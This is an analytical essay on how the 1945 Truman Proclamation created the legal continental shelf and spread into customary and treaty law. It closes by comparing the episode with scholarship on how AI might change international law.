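# The 1945 Truman Proclamation on the continental shelf as a precedent for technology-driven legal change

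## What did the United States claim in 1945, and did technology cause it?

The Truman Proclamation is a policy statement that US President Harry S. Truman signed on 28 September 1945. The United States used it to claim the oil and other minerals of its continental shelf, the shallow submerged edge of the continent, far beyond the narrow belt of sea that coastal states then controlled. No treaty gave the United States this right, but other governments copied the claim, and it became part of the general law of the sea.

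Lawyers often treat the Truman Proclamation as a case of technology changing international law, in which engineers learned to drill at sea and the law followed. It can also be read as an exercise of power, in which the strongest state of the day took something unowned and kept it. Both readings matter for advanced AI, which could open up new resources and new kinds of state conduct faster than diplomats write treaties. But relying on either reading requires first knowing what Truman claimed and how far offshore drilling had progressed when he claimed it.

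### The sea and its floor before 1945

*The Truman Proclamation on the Continental Shelf* (Scharf, 2013) recounts that until the first general treaties of 1958, the law of the sea was mainly custom and divided the sea into two zones. A coastal state was sovereign over its territorial sea, which the United States measured at three nautical miles, by tradition the range of a cannon on the shore. Everything further out was high seas, where ships of every state could sail and fish and which no state could own.

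The law was less settled for the seabed beneath the high seas, because almost nobody had yet had a use for it. Legal writers could treat it as *res communis*, which anyone may use and no one may own, or as *res nullius*, which belongs to no one until somebody takes it. According to *Crisis as Catalyst*, a Just Security essay on the legal history of seabed minerals, offshore oil in 1945 was *res nullius*, but the rule was of little use to drillers because it was undeveloped and no state or company had ever staked a claim under it. In 1918 an American asked for permission to build a platform in the Gulf of Mexico. The State Department refused him a licence and suggested that he proceed at his own risk if foreign countries did not object. Washington continued to decline oil companies' requests for firmer legal backing.

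Changing this meant changing customary international law, which is unwritten. A customary rule exists when states generally follow a practice (state practice) and accept it as legally required or permitted (*opinio juris*). No legislature makes these rules, so a government that wants a new one can act as if it already had the right and see how other states respond. They may copy it, protest or stay silent, and lawyers treat silence from a state that could have protested as acceptance, or acquiescence. Truman's proclamation was a unilateral claim of this kind.

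### The text of Proclamation 2667

Truman (1945) declared that the United States regarded the natural resources of the subsoil and seabed of the continental shelf "as appertaining to the United States, subject to its jurisdiction and control". He claimed only these resources, not the water above them or the fish in it. Jurisdiction and control is less than the sovereignty a state has over its land and territorial sea, but it is enough to license drillers and keep others out.

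Truman's choice of verb also matters. He wrote as though the resources already belonged with the coast and the government was only acknowledging this, not annexing them. A right of that sort does not depend on discovering, occupying or working the seabed, so a state with no drilling industry has it as fully as a state with a large one.

The second sentence says that where the shelf reaches another state's shores, or is shared with an adjacent state, the United States and that state would settle the boundary on "equitable principles". Truman offered no formula for determining those principles. The third sentence keeps the waters above the shelf as high seas, with free and unimpeded navigation.

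The proclamation gives four reasons for its claim. Anyone who works the seabed needs cooperation and protection from the shore. The shelf can be regarded as an extension of the land mass and so naturally belongs to it. Oil pools and mineral deposits often extend out to sea from under the land. And a coastal nation has to watch, for its own protection, the kind of activity off its shores that extraction involves. These reasons are not equally strong. The one about shared deposits is good close to the coast, where a driller just outside the three-mile line might drain a field that begins inside it, but it does little to support a claim to a separate field a hundred miles out. All four favour the nearest state, regardless of who owns the drills, so any coastal government could make the same argument.

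Truman's proclamation did not say how far out the shelf extends. A White House press release described it as "generally" the submerged land next to the continent under no more than 100 fathoms (600 feet) of water, and put the area at 750,000 square miles, about a quarter of the land area of the forty-eight states. This description was not part of the proclamation and did not set an exact boundary. The legal definition has since moved far from both geology and depth. The shelf now extends 200 nautical miles from the coast, and further where the seabed meets certain tests, as Baumert (2024) explains in *The Continental Shelf Beyond 200 Nautical Miles*.

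### The fisheries proclamation

Truman signed a second, much more cautious proclamation the same day, number 2668. Truman (1945), in *Policy of the United States with Respect to Coastal Fisheries*, declared it "proper" to establish conservation zones in the high seas off the American coast, but did not establish any. Where only Americans fished, the United States would regulate the zone. Where foreigners also fished legitimately, it would establish zones by agreement with their governments. He conceded the same right to every other state, provided it recognised any American fishing interests off its own shores.

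The fishing policy was older than the oil policy. In 1937 Roosevelt asked for a study of a new policy on offshore fishing in Alaska, arguing that a nation may protect its food supply in adjacent waters (*Memorandum by President Roosevelt to the Counselor of the Department of State*). The complaint was about Japanese boats, and officials still gave them as a reason in 1945, according to a New Zealand newspaper, the Timaru Herald (*U.S. Oil Rights*, 1945).

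The text suggests most of the reasons the United States claimed less over fish than over oil. Foreign crews were already fishing in some of these waters and had rights that their governments would defend, whereas nobody was drilling beyond the three-mile line. Americans also fished, or might fish, off other countries' coasts, and a broad claim would have given those countries grounds to exclude them. The drafting history is consistent with this explanation. The version that President Franklin Roosevelt approved in March 1945 would have allowed the United States, "when conditions warrant", to restrict a zone to its own fishermen, but those words were gone by September.

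### How far the drillers had got

Truman himself gave a technological explanation for the claim. He cited expert opinion that, with "modern technological progress", use of the shelf's resources was "already practicable" or would become so "at an early date". The press release attributed rapid advances in knowledge and equipment to the war.

Both passages are narrower than the popular account. According to the release, prewar technology had already allowed some extraction inside the three-mile limit. Wartime advances now made possible the "determination" of the resources outside it, and determining what lies under the seabed is different from extracting it.

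The drilling record supports this distinction. Oil companies had worked from piers off California since the 1890s. According to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill's *The History of Offshore Oil and Gas in the United States*, the first freestanding structure in the ocean was the Creole platform off Louisiana, which began producing in March 1938. It stood a mile and a half out, in fourteen feet of water, and its crew commuted by shrimp boat. The war then paused offshore development. In 1947 Kerr-McGee drilled the first productive well out of sight of land, 10.5 miles from the Louisiana coast. The trade magazine *Offshore* (2014) dates its completion to 14 November, a little over two years after the proclamation. Even at that distance, the water was only about sixteen feet deep.

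The industry took much longer to become able to drill in 600 feet of water, the depth given in the press release. In the mid-1950s it still called 60 feet "deepwater". In August 1962, after a successful test in 300 feet, Shell announced a floating platform equipped to work in 600. The claim therefore preceded the drilling technology by two years in distance from shore and by about seventeen in water depth.

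Technology still played a part. Wartime sonar and radio positioning proved valuable for exploration at sea, and contractors bought surplus landing craft cheaply and turned them into drilling tenders and supply boats. Geologists had good grounds for expecting oil, since the salt domes that trapped it along the Texas coast plainly continued under the Gulf. The government acted on a sound forecast. Technology was therefore a different kind of cause from the one in the popular account, in which a new capability arrives and the law then has to adapt to it.

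### Wartime planning and the quarrel with the states

The forecast came, in a sense, from Harold Ickes, Roosevelt's Secretary of the Interior, who believed that the country was running out of oil. He raised the shelf with Roosevelt on 5 June 1943. Within days, Hull (1943) replied in *Memorandum by the Secretary of State to President Roosevelt* that the State Department already had a committee on the subject, appointed in May to study coastal fisheries and other marine resources. A year later, in *The Secretary of the Interior (Ickes) to the Secretary of State*, Ickes described his aim as "laying the ground work" for use of the shelf's resources, which suggests that he was planning ahead.

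Officials from the State and Interior departments, including the heads of the Geological Survey and the Fish and Wildlife Service, met in July 1944. By September they had agreed on two texts, which Long submitted for approval in *Memorandum by the Assistant Secretary of State (Long)* (1944). Roosevelt approved them on 31 March 1945, in a joint memorandum from Acting Secretary of State Joseph Grew and Ickes, *Resources of the Continental Shelf and Coastal Fisheries* (1945). The three sentences on the shelf went into Truman's proclamation word for word.

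Postwar economic needs and technological change, which Scharf, an American international lawyer, gives as the causes of the new law, may well explain why other states took up the idea. This common explanation cannot account for the American draft, because the Americans had the text a year before the war ended, and the postwar surge in demand for gasoline surprised even the oil companies. Fear of wartime scarcity is a better explanation. The agreed text also contained only the claim, without mentioning technical progress or any of the proclamation's four reasons. The officials had presumably discussed such things in more than a year of study, so the omission does not prove that the reasons were an afterthought. But the proclamation's justification is a public case for a decision that two presidents had already approved.

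At the time of the proclamation, California, Texas and Louisiana were leasing the seabed off their shores, and the federal government disputed their title to it. A note apparently in Truman's hand on an April 1945 memorandum by Grew and Ickes (1945), *Resources of the Continental Shelf and Coastal Fisheries*, reads "Federal control should exist beyond low tide I think." Even so, the documents suggest that the proclamation was not directed against the states. One of the executive orders in *President Truman's Proclamations on U.S. Policy Concerning Natural Resources of Sea Bed* (1945) placed the shelf's resources under the Secretary of the Interior, pending legislation, but expressly left the question of federal or state ownership to Congress and the courts. The press release repeated this disclaimer. The staff history for the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill comes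 close to the opposite reading when it uses the word "defy" for the three states' continued leasing after the proclamation.

The Supreme Court ruled for the federal government against California in 1947 and against Louisiana and Texas in 1950. Offshore leasing then stalled for three years while Congress argued. In 1953 Congress gave the states the seabed out to three miles, with a wider belt for Texas and western Florida, and put the rest under federal control. The first federal lease sale took place in 1954, nine years after the proclamation. The government would probably have moved faster if rigs had been waiting at the three-mile line. The delay does show how much drillers cared about secure title, which engineering could not supply.

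### Older claims to the seabed

Governments had legally separated the seabed from the water above it before Truman's proclamation. Britain and Venezuela divided the floor of the Gulf of Paria, between Venezuela and Trinidad, by a treaty of 26 February 1942, reprinted in the United Nations' *International Treaties and Supplementary Legislation*. Each promised to make no claim on the other's side of a line and to recognise any rights the other had "lawfully acquired" there. In August Britain annexed its share to Trinidad and Tobago. The treaty and the British order left the waters and navigation as they were, much as Truman did three years later. But the treaty covered one gulf and bound only its two parties, and Britain framed its claim as a traditional annexation. Truman had no treaty partner, and he justified his claim with reasons that would apply to any coast. Lists of forerunners usually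 also include a 1944 Argentine decree on offshore mineral reserves.

The idea of the shelf as a natural limit is older still and was first applied to fishing. Cosford's *The Continental Shelf 1910-1945* starts with a Portuguese decree of 1910 that banned steam trawling inside the 100-fathom line, the depth the White House later chose. The Argentine jurists Storni and Suárez argued in 1916 and 1918 for national control of the waters above the shelf, and the Spaniard Odón de Buen called the shelf "a submerged part of our territory". Cosford does not treat these as precedents for 1945, because their proponents wanted the fish, whereas Truman wanted the minerals and did not claim the waters above them. Still, the idea that the shelf belongs to the land was circulating more than twenty-five years before Truman used it.

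The prospect of offshore drilling explains why officials in 1943 thought the seabed worth claiming when their predecessors in 1918 had shown little interest. It does not explain the form of the claim, and the two proclamations of 28 September are the best evidence of this. Truman cited technical change in both, better drilling in one and more intensive fishing in the other, but he claimed exclusive control over the oil and offered to share control of the fish. He treated them differently because of who was already using each resource and what Americans stood to lose abroad.

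Truman could instead have claimed that offshore oil belonged to whoever took it first. Under that rule, the country with the best equipment, which in 1945 was the United States, could have gone after oil off any coast in the world. Just Security quotes a speaker at the International Law Association in 1948 who called such a system "the law of the jungle". Truman chose a rule that immediately gave the United States a very large shelf and gave every other coastal state its own, including states that could not drill a well.

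## How did one country's claim become law for everyone?

Mexico claimed its own continental shelf on 29 October 1945, a month after Truman's proclamation. Argentina followed in October 1946, Chile in June 1947 and Peru in August 1947. None copied the American text exactly. Argentina claimed the sea above its shelf as well as the seabed, and Chile and Peru, whose shelves are narrow, claimed both seabed and water out to 200 nautical miles. But within two years, five governments, including the United States, had claimed the seabed far beyond three miles from their coasts.

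The claims in the Persian Gulf were less spontaneous. Britain controlled the foreign relations of the Trucial sheikhdoms, now the United Arab Emirates, and in the spring of 1949 British and American officials planned standard proclamations for the Gulf rulers. The letters are in the Qatar Digital Library's *Correspondence regarding the land beneath the sea outside territorial waters*. On 8 June the British Political Agent in Bahrain sent his clerk in Sharjah a proclamation for each sheikh to publish "in exactly the form in which it is given". If a sheikh did so, Britain would recognise the seabed off his shores as his by right. The clerk went first to Abu Dhabi, where Sheikh Shakhbut signed and published his proclamation on 10 June. By 20 June the clerk had collected the other five proclamations.

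One office drafted all six proclamations, so they are weak evidence that each ruler believed the claim was lawful and better evidence of what Britain believed, or wanted to be true. But the sheikhs were not simply Britain's tools. Shakhbut soon used his new claim to the seabed against a British oil company.

### Lauterpacht and Lord Asquith disagree

Hersch Lauterpacht, a Cambridge professor and later a judge of the International Court of Justice, reviewed the claims in 1950. *The Outer Limits of the Continental Shelf Under Customary International Law* (Baumert, 2018) quotes his remark that a major legal change had seldom come about peacefully "more rapidly and amidst more general acquiescence and approval". Lauterpacht was not a neutral observer, because he was advising oil companies in the Gulf, one of which was in a dispute that depended partly on this doctrine.

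In 1939 Shakhbut had granted that company, Petroleum Development (Trucial Coast), a 75-year oil concession. After the 1949 proclamation the company argued that its contract covered the shelf too. Shakhbut replied that it covered only land, because he wanted to sell the shelf rights to an American firm. Lord Asquith, a British judge acting as arbitrator, ruled in 1951 that the company had rights to the seabed under the territorial sea but not to the shelf. He reasoned that nobody in 1939 could have meant to sell rights under a doctrine that did not yet exist. He added that even in 1951 the doctrine had too many gaps and unsettled points to count as an established rule. *Lord Asquith and the Continental Shelf* (1952), an editorial comment in the American Journal of International Law, noted that another arbitrator had reached a similar result for Qatar in 1950.

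Asquith's remark about the state of the law is the best evidence that Truman did not change it overnight, but the award bound only the two parties, and the 1939 date was probably enough to decide the case without the remark. Asquith also did not take the shelf away from Abu Dhabi, and in practice Shakhbut won the freedom to sell it separately.

Lawyers also disagreed about why a coastal state should have the shelf. Ranganathan, in *Ocean Floor Grab*, describes two camps. Lauterpacht and others held that the shelf belonged to the coast by nature. The British lawyer Humphrey Waldock held that a state had to occupy it effectively, for instance by drilling, without objection from other states. Both camps feared a land grab. Waldock's side worried that claims based on nature had no obvious limit, as the 200-mile claims suggested. The other side worried that an occupation test would favour countries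 that could already drill.

### The 1958 Convention

The International Law Commission, a body of jurists that drafts treaties for the United Nations, worked on the law of the continental shelf from 1950 to 1956. Its 1951 draft set the shelf's outer limit as far out as the seabed could be exploited, its 1953 draft set it at a depth of 200 metres, and its final draft of 1956 combined the two. Governments adopted the combined limit at Geneva in 1958, in the Convention on the Continental Shelf. Article 1 defined the shelf as the seabed adjacent to the coast down to a depth of 200 metres, or beyond that to wherever the depth of water "admits of the exploitation of the natural resources".

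Under this second test, the size of the shelf depended on engineering. Ranganathan points out that the claimant did not have to be able to exploit the deeper seabed itself, as long as somebody could. The Commission's chairman thought the word "adjacent" would keep the shelf within about 25 miles of the coast, but governments and oil companies increasingly ignored this during the 1960s. The 200-metre line would not last long either, since Shell's 1962 platform could already work at nearly that depth.

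Article 2 was much clearer. It gave the coastal state exclusive rights to the shelf's resources, even if the state had not occupied the shelf or proclaimed a claim to it. This settled the argument with Waldock in favour of states that could not yet drill. The Convention came into force in June 1964, after 22 states had joined.

### The North Sea judgment of 1969

West Germany had signed the Convention but never ratified it, and it had reason for caution because its North Sea coast bends inwards between Denmark and the Netherlands. Article 6 of the Convention required neighbours to divide their shelves along a line equidistant from their coasts, unless they agreed otherwise or there were special circumstances. On an inward-curving coast, two equidistance lines converge and cut the middle state off from the shelf farther out. Denmark and the Netherlands argued that equidistance had become customary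 law and so bound West Germany even though it had not ratified the Convention.

The International Court of Justice (1969) treated it as beyond doubt that a coastal state has a right to its continental shelf automatically and from the start, because the shelf is a "natural prolongation" of its land under the sea. In paragraph 47, the judges traced this rule to Truman's proclamation. They wrote that it was not the first document on the subject but "soon came to be regarded as the starting point of the positive law", and that its doctrine of an original and exclusive right had prevailed over every other theory.

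The Court then refused to accept equidistance as customary law. The Commission had proposed the method with considerable hesitation, after asking a committee of hydrographers about boundaries in the territorial sea. The Convention allowed states to make reservations to Article 6, but not to Articles 1 to 3, on the shelf and the coastal state's rights. The 39 states that had joined were too few to make the rule general. Denmark and the Netherlands could cite only about fifteen boundaries drawn by equidistance. Over half the states involved were, or soon became, parties to the Convention and were presumably applying it. The Court found "not a shred of evidence" that the others thought the law required the method, and they might have used it because it was convenient.

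The Court tested the equidistance rule more strictly than the basic right. It looked for evidence that states had drawn equidistance lines because they believed the law required it, but it hardly examined the practice behind the right. The simplest explanation is that nobody in the case contested the right, including West Germany, which wanted a larger shelf. The judgment is strong evidence that the right was general law by 1969, but weaker evidence of when or how it became so. The Court described the right as existing from the start, which, taken literally, means it already existed in 1918, when the State Department refused to license a platform in the Gulf.

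Truman's "equitable principles" also influenced the outcome on boundaries. The Court found that agreement and equity had underlain the whole history of shelf boundaries since the Proclamation, and it left the three governments to negotiate on that basis.

### How far the shelf now extends

In December 1969 the UN General Assembly declared that the 1958 definition was not precise enough and that customary law on the point was inconclusive. Governments negotiated its replacement, Article 76 of UNCLOS, from 1973 to 1982. The article starts from the continental margin, which is the geological shelf plus the slope and rise leading down to the deep ocean floor. Every coastal state gets 200 nautical miles of seabed, even if its margin is narrower. If the margin extends further, so does the legal shelf, up to a cap.

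Suppose that three countries face open ocean and that their margins end 120, 280 and 420 nautical miles from the coast. The first has a legal shelf of 200 miles, the last 80 of which are not part of its margin at all. The second has 280, if its survey data satisfy the treaty's formulas, which measure outwards from the foot of the slope by sediment thickness or by a fixed distance of 60 miles. The third runs into the cap. Its shelf may reach 350 miles from the coast, or 100 miles beyond the line where the water is 2,500 metres deep, whichever is further. If that depth line is 220 miles out, the second figure is only 320, so the country takes 350 and loses the last 70 miles of its margin. If the line is 300 miles out, the limit is 400 and it loses 20. (On underwater ridges the 350-mile limit generally applies regardless.)

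In return for this extra seabed, states with wide margins accepted Article 82, which requires payments on what they extract there. A state that extracts minerals beyond 200 miles owes nothing for the first five years at a site. In the sixth year it owes 1 per cent of the value or volume of production, and the rate rises by one point a year until it reaches 7 per cent in the twelfth. A state whose field produces $1 billion a year would owe $10 million in year six and $70 million a year from year twelve. The International Seabed Authority, the treaty's deep-sea mining body, distributes the money to the treaty's members, with particular regard for poor and landlocked ones. A developing country that is a net importer of the mineral is exempt.

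The United States never joined UNCLOS, but on 19 December 2023 it published the outer limits of its shelf beyond 200 miles. They enclose about a million square kilometres in seven areas, more than half of it in the Arctic. Baumert, a State Department lawyer writing in a personal capacity, defends the announcement by arguing that the formulas and caps of Article 76 have become customary law and so apply to every state. In his view, customary law does not include the treaty's duties to submit the limits to a commission of 21 scientific experts, which 75 states had done, or to make payments under Article 82.

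Critics call this picking and choosing. Baumert replies that Washington chose provisions by their legal status, not their usefulness, since it also applied the caps, which can shrink a shelf. He adds that the American limits are restrained. Where the American and Canadian areas overlap in the Atlantic, Canada drew its line more than 30 nautical miles further out. His reply is fair on the caps but less convincing on the payments, because the negotiators conceded the wide shelf and the payments together, and a country outside the treaty gets the wide shelf without owing the payments. Nobody is mining the American areas yet, and Baumert accepts that Washington will have to decide what to do if that changes.

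The Court was still adding to customary law in 2023. Nicaragua claimed a shelf beyond 200 miles that would have run into the seabed within 200 miles of Colombia, which has also not joined UNCLOS. *Constraining the continental shelf beyond 200 nautical miles in maritime delimitation cases* quotes the judges' ruling that under customary law such a shelf "may not extend within 200 nautical miles" of another state's baselines, the lines along the coast from which states measure their zones. So if the country with the 280-mile margin had a neighbour 400 miles away across the water, it would have to stop its shelf 200 miles out.

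The judges relied mainly on the fact that most states, in their submissions to the expert commission, had not claimed seabed within 200 miles of their neighbours' coasts. They treated this restraint as a sign of legal belief, while accepting that states may have had other motives. In 1969 the same possibility had helped defeat the argument that equidistance was customary law. The two approaches are hard to reconcile, and any prediction of when a practice will become law has to account for both.

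### Was it instant?

Scharf credits Lauterpacht with describing the shelf doctrine in 1950 as virtually "instant custom". The theory usually known by that name comes from the jurist Bin Cheng, who wrote in 1965 about UN resolutions on outer space. Cheng argued that if states clearly accept a rule as law, it can bind them at once, without a period of practice. Many lawyers reject this because it removes state practice, one of custom's two elements. The shelf is not a good example of Cheng's theory, since states acted repeatedly and for years did not agree on exactly what they were accepting.

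Scharf's own idea, the "Grotian moment", is less radical. The term comes from the seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius and describes a fundamental change in the world that makes practice and belief, both still required for custom, accumulate unusually fast. The Court allowed for this in 1969 when it said that a new custom could form in a short time, but only if practice during that time was "extensive and virtually uniform", including among the states most affected.

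State practice on the continental shelf was extensive by the early 1950s but far from uniform. Judge Fouad Ammoun recalled in his separate opinion (1969) that the concept itself was still controversial up to the 1958 Geneva conference. Baumert (2024) credits the proclamation and "the ensuing decade of state practice" with turning a physical feature into a legal one. Baumert (2018) notes that the shelf's outer limit was still not fully settled nearly seventy years after Lauterpacht praised the speed of the change.

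Dating the basic right and the outer limit separately resolves most of this disagreement. The right took about thirteen years to establish, from 1945 to the Convention of 1958, which is fast for custom but not instant. States found it much harder to agree on the outer limit, which took 37 years to define workably and which the Court was still refining in 2023.

### Why so few states objected

Truman appealed to reason and justice and cited no existing law, yet Ranganathan notes that his claim met no resistance. The main reason is probably that most governments able to object had coasts of their own, and protesting would have meant arguing against their own right to make the same claim. The claim also took nothing that anyone was using. Ships could sail above the shelf as before, and no foreign company was drilling there. A protesting government could have cited no treaty that assigned the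 seabed to anyone else or forbade states to claim it. The two leading naval powers, which might have enforced a different rule, both supported this one.

Much of Africa and Asia was still under colonial rule in 1945 and had no say, so the governments that stayed silent at first were a fairly small group. This matters less because most of the new coastal states welcomed the continental shelf doctrine after independence, and many wanted the shelf to be wider.

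It is hard to say how much each condition contributed, because they were all present at once. The wider Latin American claims offer a rough comparison. They came from the same years and often cited the same doctrine, but they covered waters where foreigners already fished, and they met protests from the start.

### The 200-mile claims and the states left out

The United States also protested, sending notes to Argentina, Chile and Peru in July 1948 and insisting that Truman had not claimed the water. The argument was correct but had little effect. In August 1952 Chile, Ecuador and Peru jointly declared sovereignty over the sea out to at least 200 nautical miles. Ecuador and Peru began seizing American tuna boats, and in 1954 Congress passed a law to reimburse the owners for the fines. Ranganathan, drawing on a 1956 survey, lists ten states that went beyond Truman's claim, including Mexico,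 Iceland and South Korea.

By 1970 the Pentagon feared that claims to the seabed would keep turning into claims to the water above it, and that its submarines would be shut out of foreign coastal seas. President Nixon therefore proposed to limit every country's shelf to a depth of 200 metres, with an intermediate zone beyond it where coastal states would manage the minerals and share the revenue. American oil companies opposed him because they wanted a wider shelf. Developing states suspected a neo-colonial scheme and rejected the proposal, although some of them would have gained from it. The United States could no longer narrow the rule Truman had started 25 years earlier, and it gave up and accepted wide national zones.

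UNCLOS turned the 200-mile claims into the exclusive economic zone, in which the coastal state controls the fish and other resources of the water and seabed, while foreign ships remain free to sail through. The United States had already created a 200-mile fishing zone by law in 1976, and it declared a full economic zone in 1983. It lost free access to the tuna grounds off South America but gained one of the largest zones in the world.

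Landlocked states had no such compensation. By Baumert's figures, national shelves within 200 miles cover about 35 per cent of the world's seafloor, and extensions beyond that add roughly another 9 per cent, none of which goes to states without a coast. Under UNCLOS, these states can negotiate for a share of their neighbours' surplus fish, and they may one day receive some Article 82 money. At the UNCLOS negotiations, African states and a group of landlocked and otherwise disadvantaged states tried to end every national shelf at 200 miles, which would have left more seabed in common. They failed, largely because countries with wide margins could cite the 1958 Convention and the 1969 judgment to argue that the seabed was already theirs.

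## What does the episode show about how AI could change international law?

Lawyers were studying how new technology changes international law well before governments became concerned about AI. Colin Picker, in *A View from 40,000 Feet* (2001), called technology an "invisible hand" and described how it creates, alters and destroys international law. Matthijs Maas, now at the Institute for Law & AI in Boston, has applied this idea to AI. He set out the basic scheme in an article, *International Law Does Not Compute* (2019), developed it in his Copenhagen dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence Governance under Change*, and then expanded the dissertation into a free 600-page book, *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025).

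### Maas's three kinds of change

In Maas's account, technology changes a legal situation directly when it creates new things or makes new conduct possible, and indirectly when it shifts people's incentives or values. One invention can do both. A military AI system that could track another country's missile submarines would make new conduct possible and give that country a reason to reconsider the arms treaties it had signed. Maas then distinguishes three possible effects on the law.

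*Legal development* is the most familiar of them. States and courts add, clarify or amend rules within the existing system. For instance, maritime law long defined a ship as a "manned" vessel (Chesterman, 2026, *Architecture Without an Architect?*, a review of Maas's book), and that definition has to change before AI-steered vessels can count as ships. *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Disruption* (Liu, Maas and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes four problems that call for such changes. A rule may have the wrong scope, as the definition of a ship does. There may be no rule at all. It may be unclear which rule applies, for example because an AI system has some features of a weapon and some of a soldier. Or a rule may rest on an assumption that is no longer true. The human right to work assumes that economies need most people's labour, which advanced AI could change.

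*Legal displacement* is a change in how international law is made and applied, rather than in its content. *AI, Governance Displacement, and the (De)Fragmentation of International Law* (Maas, 2021) describes three routes: automating rule-making and dispute settlement, automating monitoring and enforcement, and replacing international law with technical systems that control behaviour directly. An AI system that searched satellite images for breaches of an arms treaty would automate monitoring. In 2019, Maas did not expect displacement to go far, and in *Infrequently asked questions about my new book* he would automate only the parts of international law that nobody contests.

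*Legal destruction* is the erosion of rules that states cannot repair or no longer want to keep. Rayón-Viña (2026), in *A Review of Matthijs M. Maas' Book, Architectures of Global AI Governance*, gives the example of AI tools built to manipulate public opinion or exploit the weaknesses of international institutions. In 2019, Maas thought legal development could in principle handle many of AI's challenges, but in practice he expected destruction in important areas, because gaps in the law would be hard to fill and AI would give powerful states less reason to join or comply with international agreements.

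### Where the continental shelf fits

The continental shelf is a case of legal development. States filled a gap in the law with tools they already had, including proclamations, silence, a treaty conference and a court. The cause was mainly indirect in Maas's sense, since nobody was drilling beyond three miles in 1945 and there was no new conduct to regulate. But governments could now expect to gain more from a claim.

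Liu and colleagues describe three steps at which a technology can unsettle the law. People invent it, recognise what it makes possible, and then use it. The second step can unsettle the law before anyone has used the technology, and Harold Ickes and his colleagues were at that step in 1943. Liu and colleagues also warn that law written this early can look odd later. Their examples include a "Centre of the Earth Treaty" that scholars proposed in the 1960s, efforts in the 1970s to regulate weather control, and the deep-seabed mining rules of 1982. Truman's officials took less of a risk, because oil companies were already working close to shore.

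Technology later changed the law of the shelf more directly. The 1958 Convention set an open-ended limit, so better drilling equipment enlarged every country's legal shelf without anyone amending the text. Rules on computing have tended to face the opposite problem. The United States defined a "supercomputer" by a fixed speed, and Maas notes that it had to revise the figure six times, from 195 million theoretical operations per second in 1991 to 85,000 million by 2001. Governments that write AI rules around a model's size or capability face the same choice between a fixed number, which soon goes out of date, and an open-ended test, which can stretch much further than its drafters intended, as the 1958 one did.

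The episode offers almost no evidence about displacement, since diplomats, arbitrators and judges did all the legal work at roughly their usual pace. Its closest example of destruction is the loss of free fishing within 200 miles of other countries' coasts, but states replaced that freedom with a new rule that most of them accepted. The episode therefore offers no reassurance against Maas's more pessimistic prediction. In 1945 the most powerful state had its own reasons to want a general rule, including fishing fleets that worked off foreign coasts. A state that needed less from others might not have sought one.

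Both reviewers think Maas pays too little attention to interests of this kind. Chesterman counts more than 400 uses of "we" in the book and asks which governments or companies the word refers to, since those with power over AI may have little reason to use it for a common purpose. Rayón-Viña finds that Maas discusses who gains and who loses from each reform only in passing. The history of the continental shelf supports their criticism. Technology explains why Washington became interested in the seabed, but the rule spread because most other governments gained a shelf of their own.

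### How AI differs from the seabed

In strict legal terms, the continental shelf episode is not a precedent for AI. Pomson, in *Methodology of identifying customary international law applicable to cyber activities* (2023), argues that lawyers cannot extend a customary rule to a new subject by interpretation, as they might a treaty. They have to look at what states did and accepted as law, and an earlier practice counts only if no significant features distinguish it from the new subject. On this view, seventy years of practice on seabed oil cannot establish any rule about AI. At most, the episode can show how states tend to behave when a new opportunity appears.

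Large differences between the continental shelf and AI limit the episode's use even as a pattern. The shelf stays where it is, and states controlled access to it, whereas private companies build most advanced AI. *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman 2025) cites a count in which industry released all but three of the dozens of significant models of 2022. Companies also make many of the later decisions, such as which safeguards a model has and when it goes on sale. Customary law depends on the conduct of states, so even a safety test that every developer ran would not create custom unless governments began to require it or to treat it as a legal duty.

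Private companies develop AI, just as they drilled for offshore oil, but states have less leverage over AI developers. An oil company needs an exclusive right to a particular site before it spends heavily there, which is why the industry kept asking Washington for legal backing. An AI developer can train and sell a model without any government obtaining a new international right on its behalf. Unlike oil, a model can also be copied, so two countries can both use the same one once its files have leaked or its developer has published them.

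AI has a physical location, because it runs on chips in data centres that draw on a power grid. Chesterman makes a similar point in his review of Maas, arguing that states keep strong powers over infrastructure, strategic inputs and the firms themselves, and that AI mostly speeds up activities already under some country's jurisdiction. These are good reasons to think governments can control AI, but they do less to support the comparison with 1945. A government already has authority over a data centre on its own land and does not need to proclaim a new right to it. Truman needed a proclamation because the seabed he wanted lay outside American territory.

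Any country with a coast received a continental shelf, whether or not it could drill, but a rule that each country controls its own data centres would give very little to a country that has none. Chesterman notes in *Silicon Sovereigns* that 750 million people still lack stable electricity.

### Satellites and cyber operations

The Truman Proclamation is a case in which the claim succeeded, so it can't show the range of possible outcomes by itself. Two other technologies give a better idea of that range. Law developed faster for one of them than it did for offshore drilling, and much more slowly for the other.

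The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. It passed over much of the world without the Soviet Union asking anyone's permission. Other governments could have objected, because states had long claimed complete sovereignty over the airspace above their land and no treaty set an upper limit, but none did. The United States had little reason to protest, because it was planning reconnaissance satellites that would have to cross Soviet territory. Judge Manfred Lachs, dissenting in the North Sea case of 1969, used this history to show how quickly states can come to recognise a freedom as law. By then, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 had put the freedom to use space in writing.

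The Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in 1960, and for a few years it also argued that spying from orbit was unlawful. It dropped the argument once it had spy satellites of its own. As with the shelf, a government accepted a rule more readily once it stood to gain from it.

Cyber operations, such as breaking into another state's computers or disabling them, have gone differently. When Pomson wrote in 2023, most of the states that had published detailed legal positions were Western. He knew of no African state that had done so and only a few in Asia, and custom requires practice that represents different regions and interests. (The African Union adopted a common position in 2024, which fills part of this gap.)

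The states that had spoken disagreed on basic terms such as "attack", which determines when the law of war's rules protecting civilians apply. Suppose a wartime cyber operation deletes a hospital's records but leaves its computers working. Denmark, Israel and others require physical damage, injury or death, so for them the deletion would not in itself be an attack. New Zealand and Japan also count a loss of functionality, so the answer would depend on whether the system could still perform its function. France and Germany are willing to count the deletion of data. Pomson concludes that such disagreement prevents a customary rule from forming.

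Secrecy probably makes it even harder to tell whether governments accept a new practice. Truman published his claim, and Sputnik broadcast a radio signal that amateurs could pick up, so other governments knew what they were being asked to tolerate. But governments usually hide their cyber operations and deny them when caught, and silence is hard to read as acceptance when no one has openly claimed a right.

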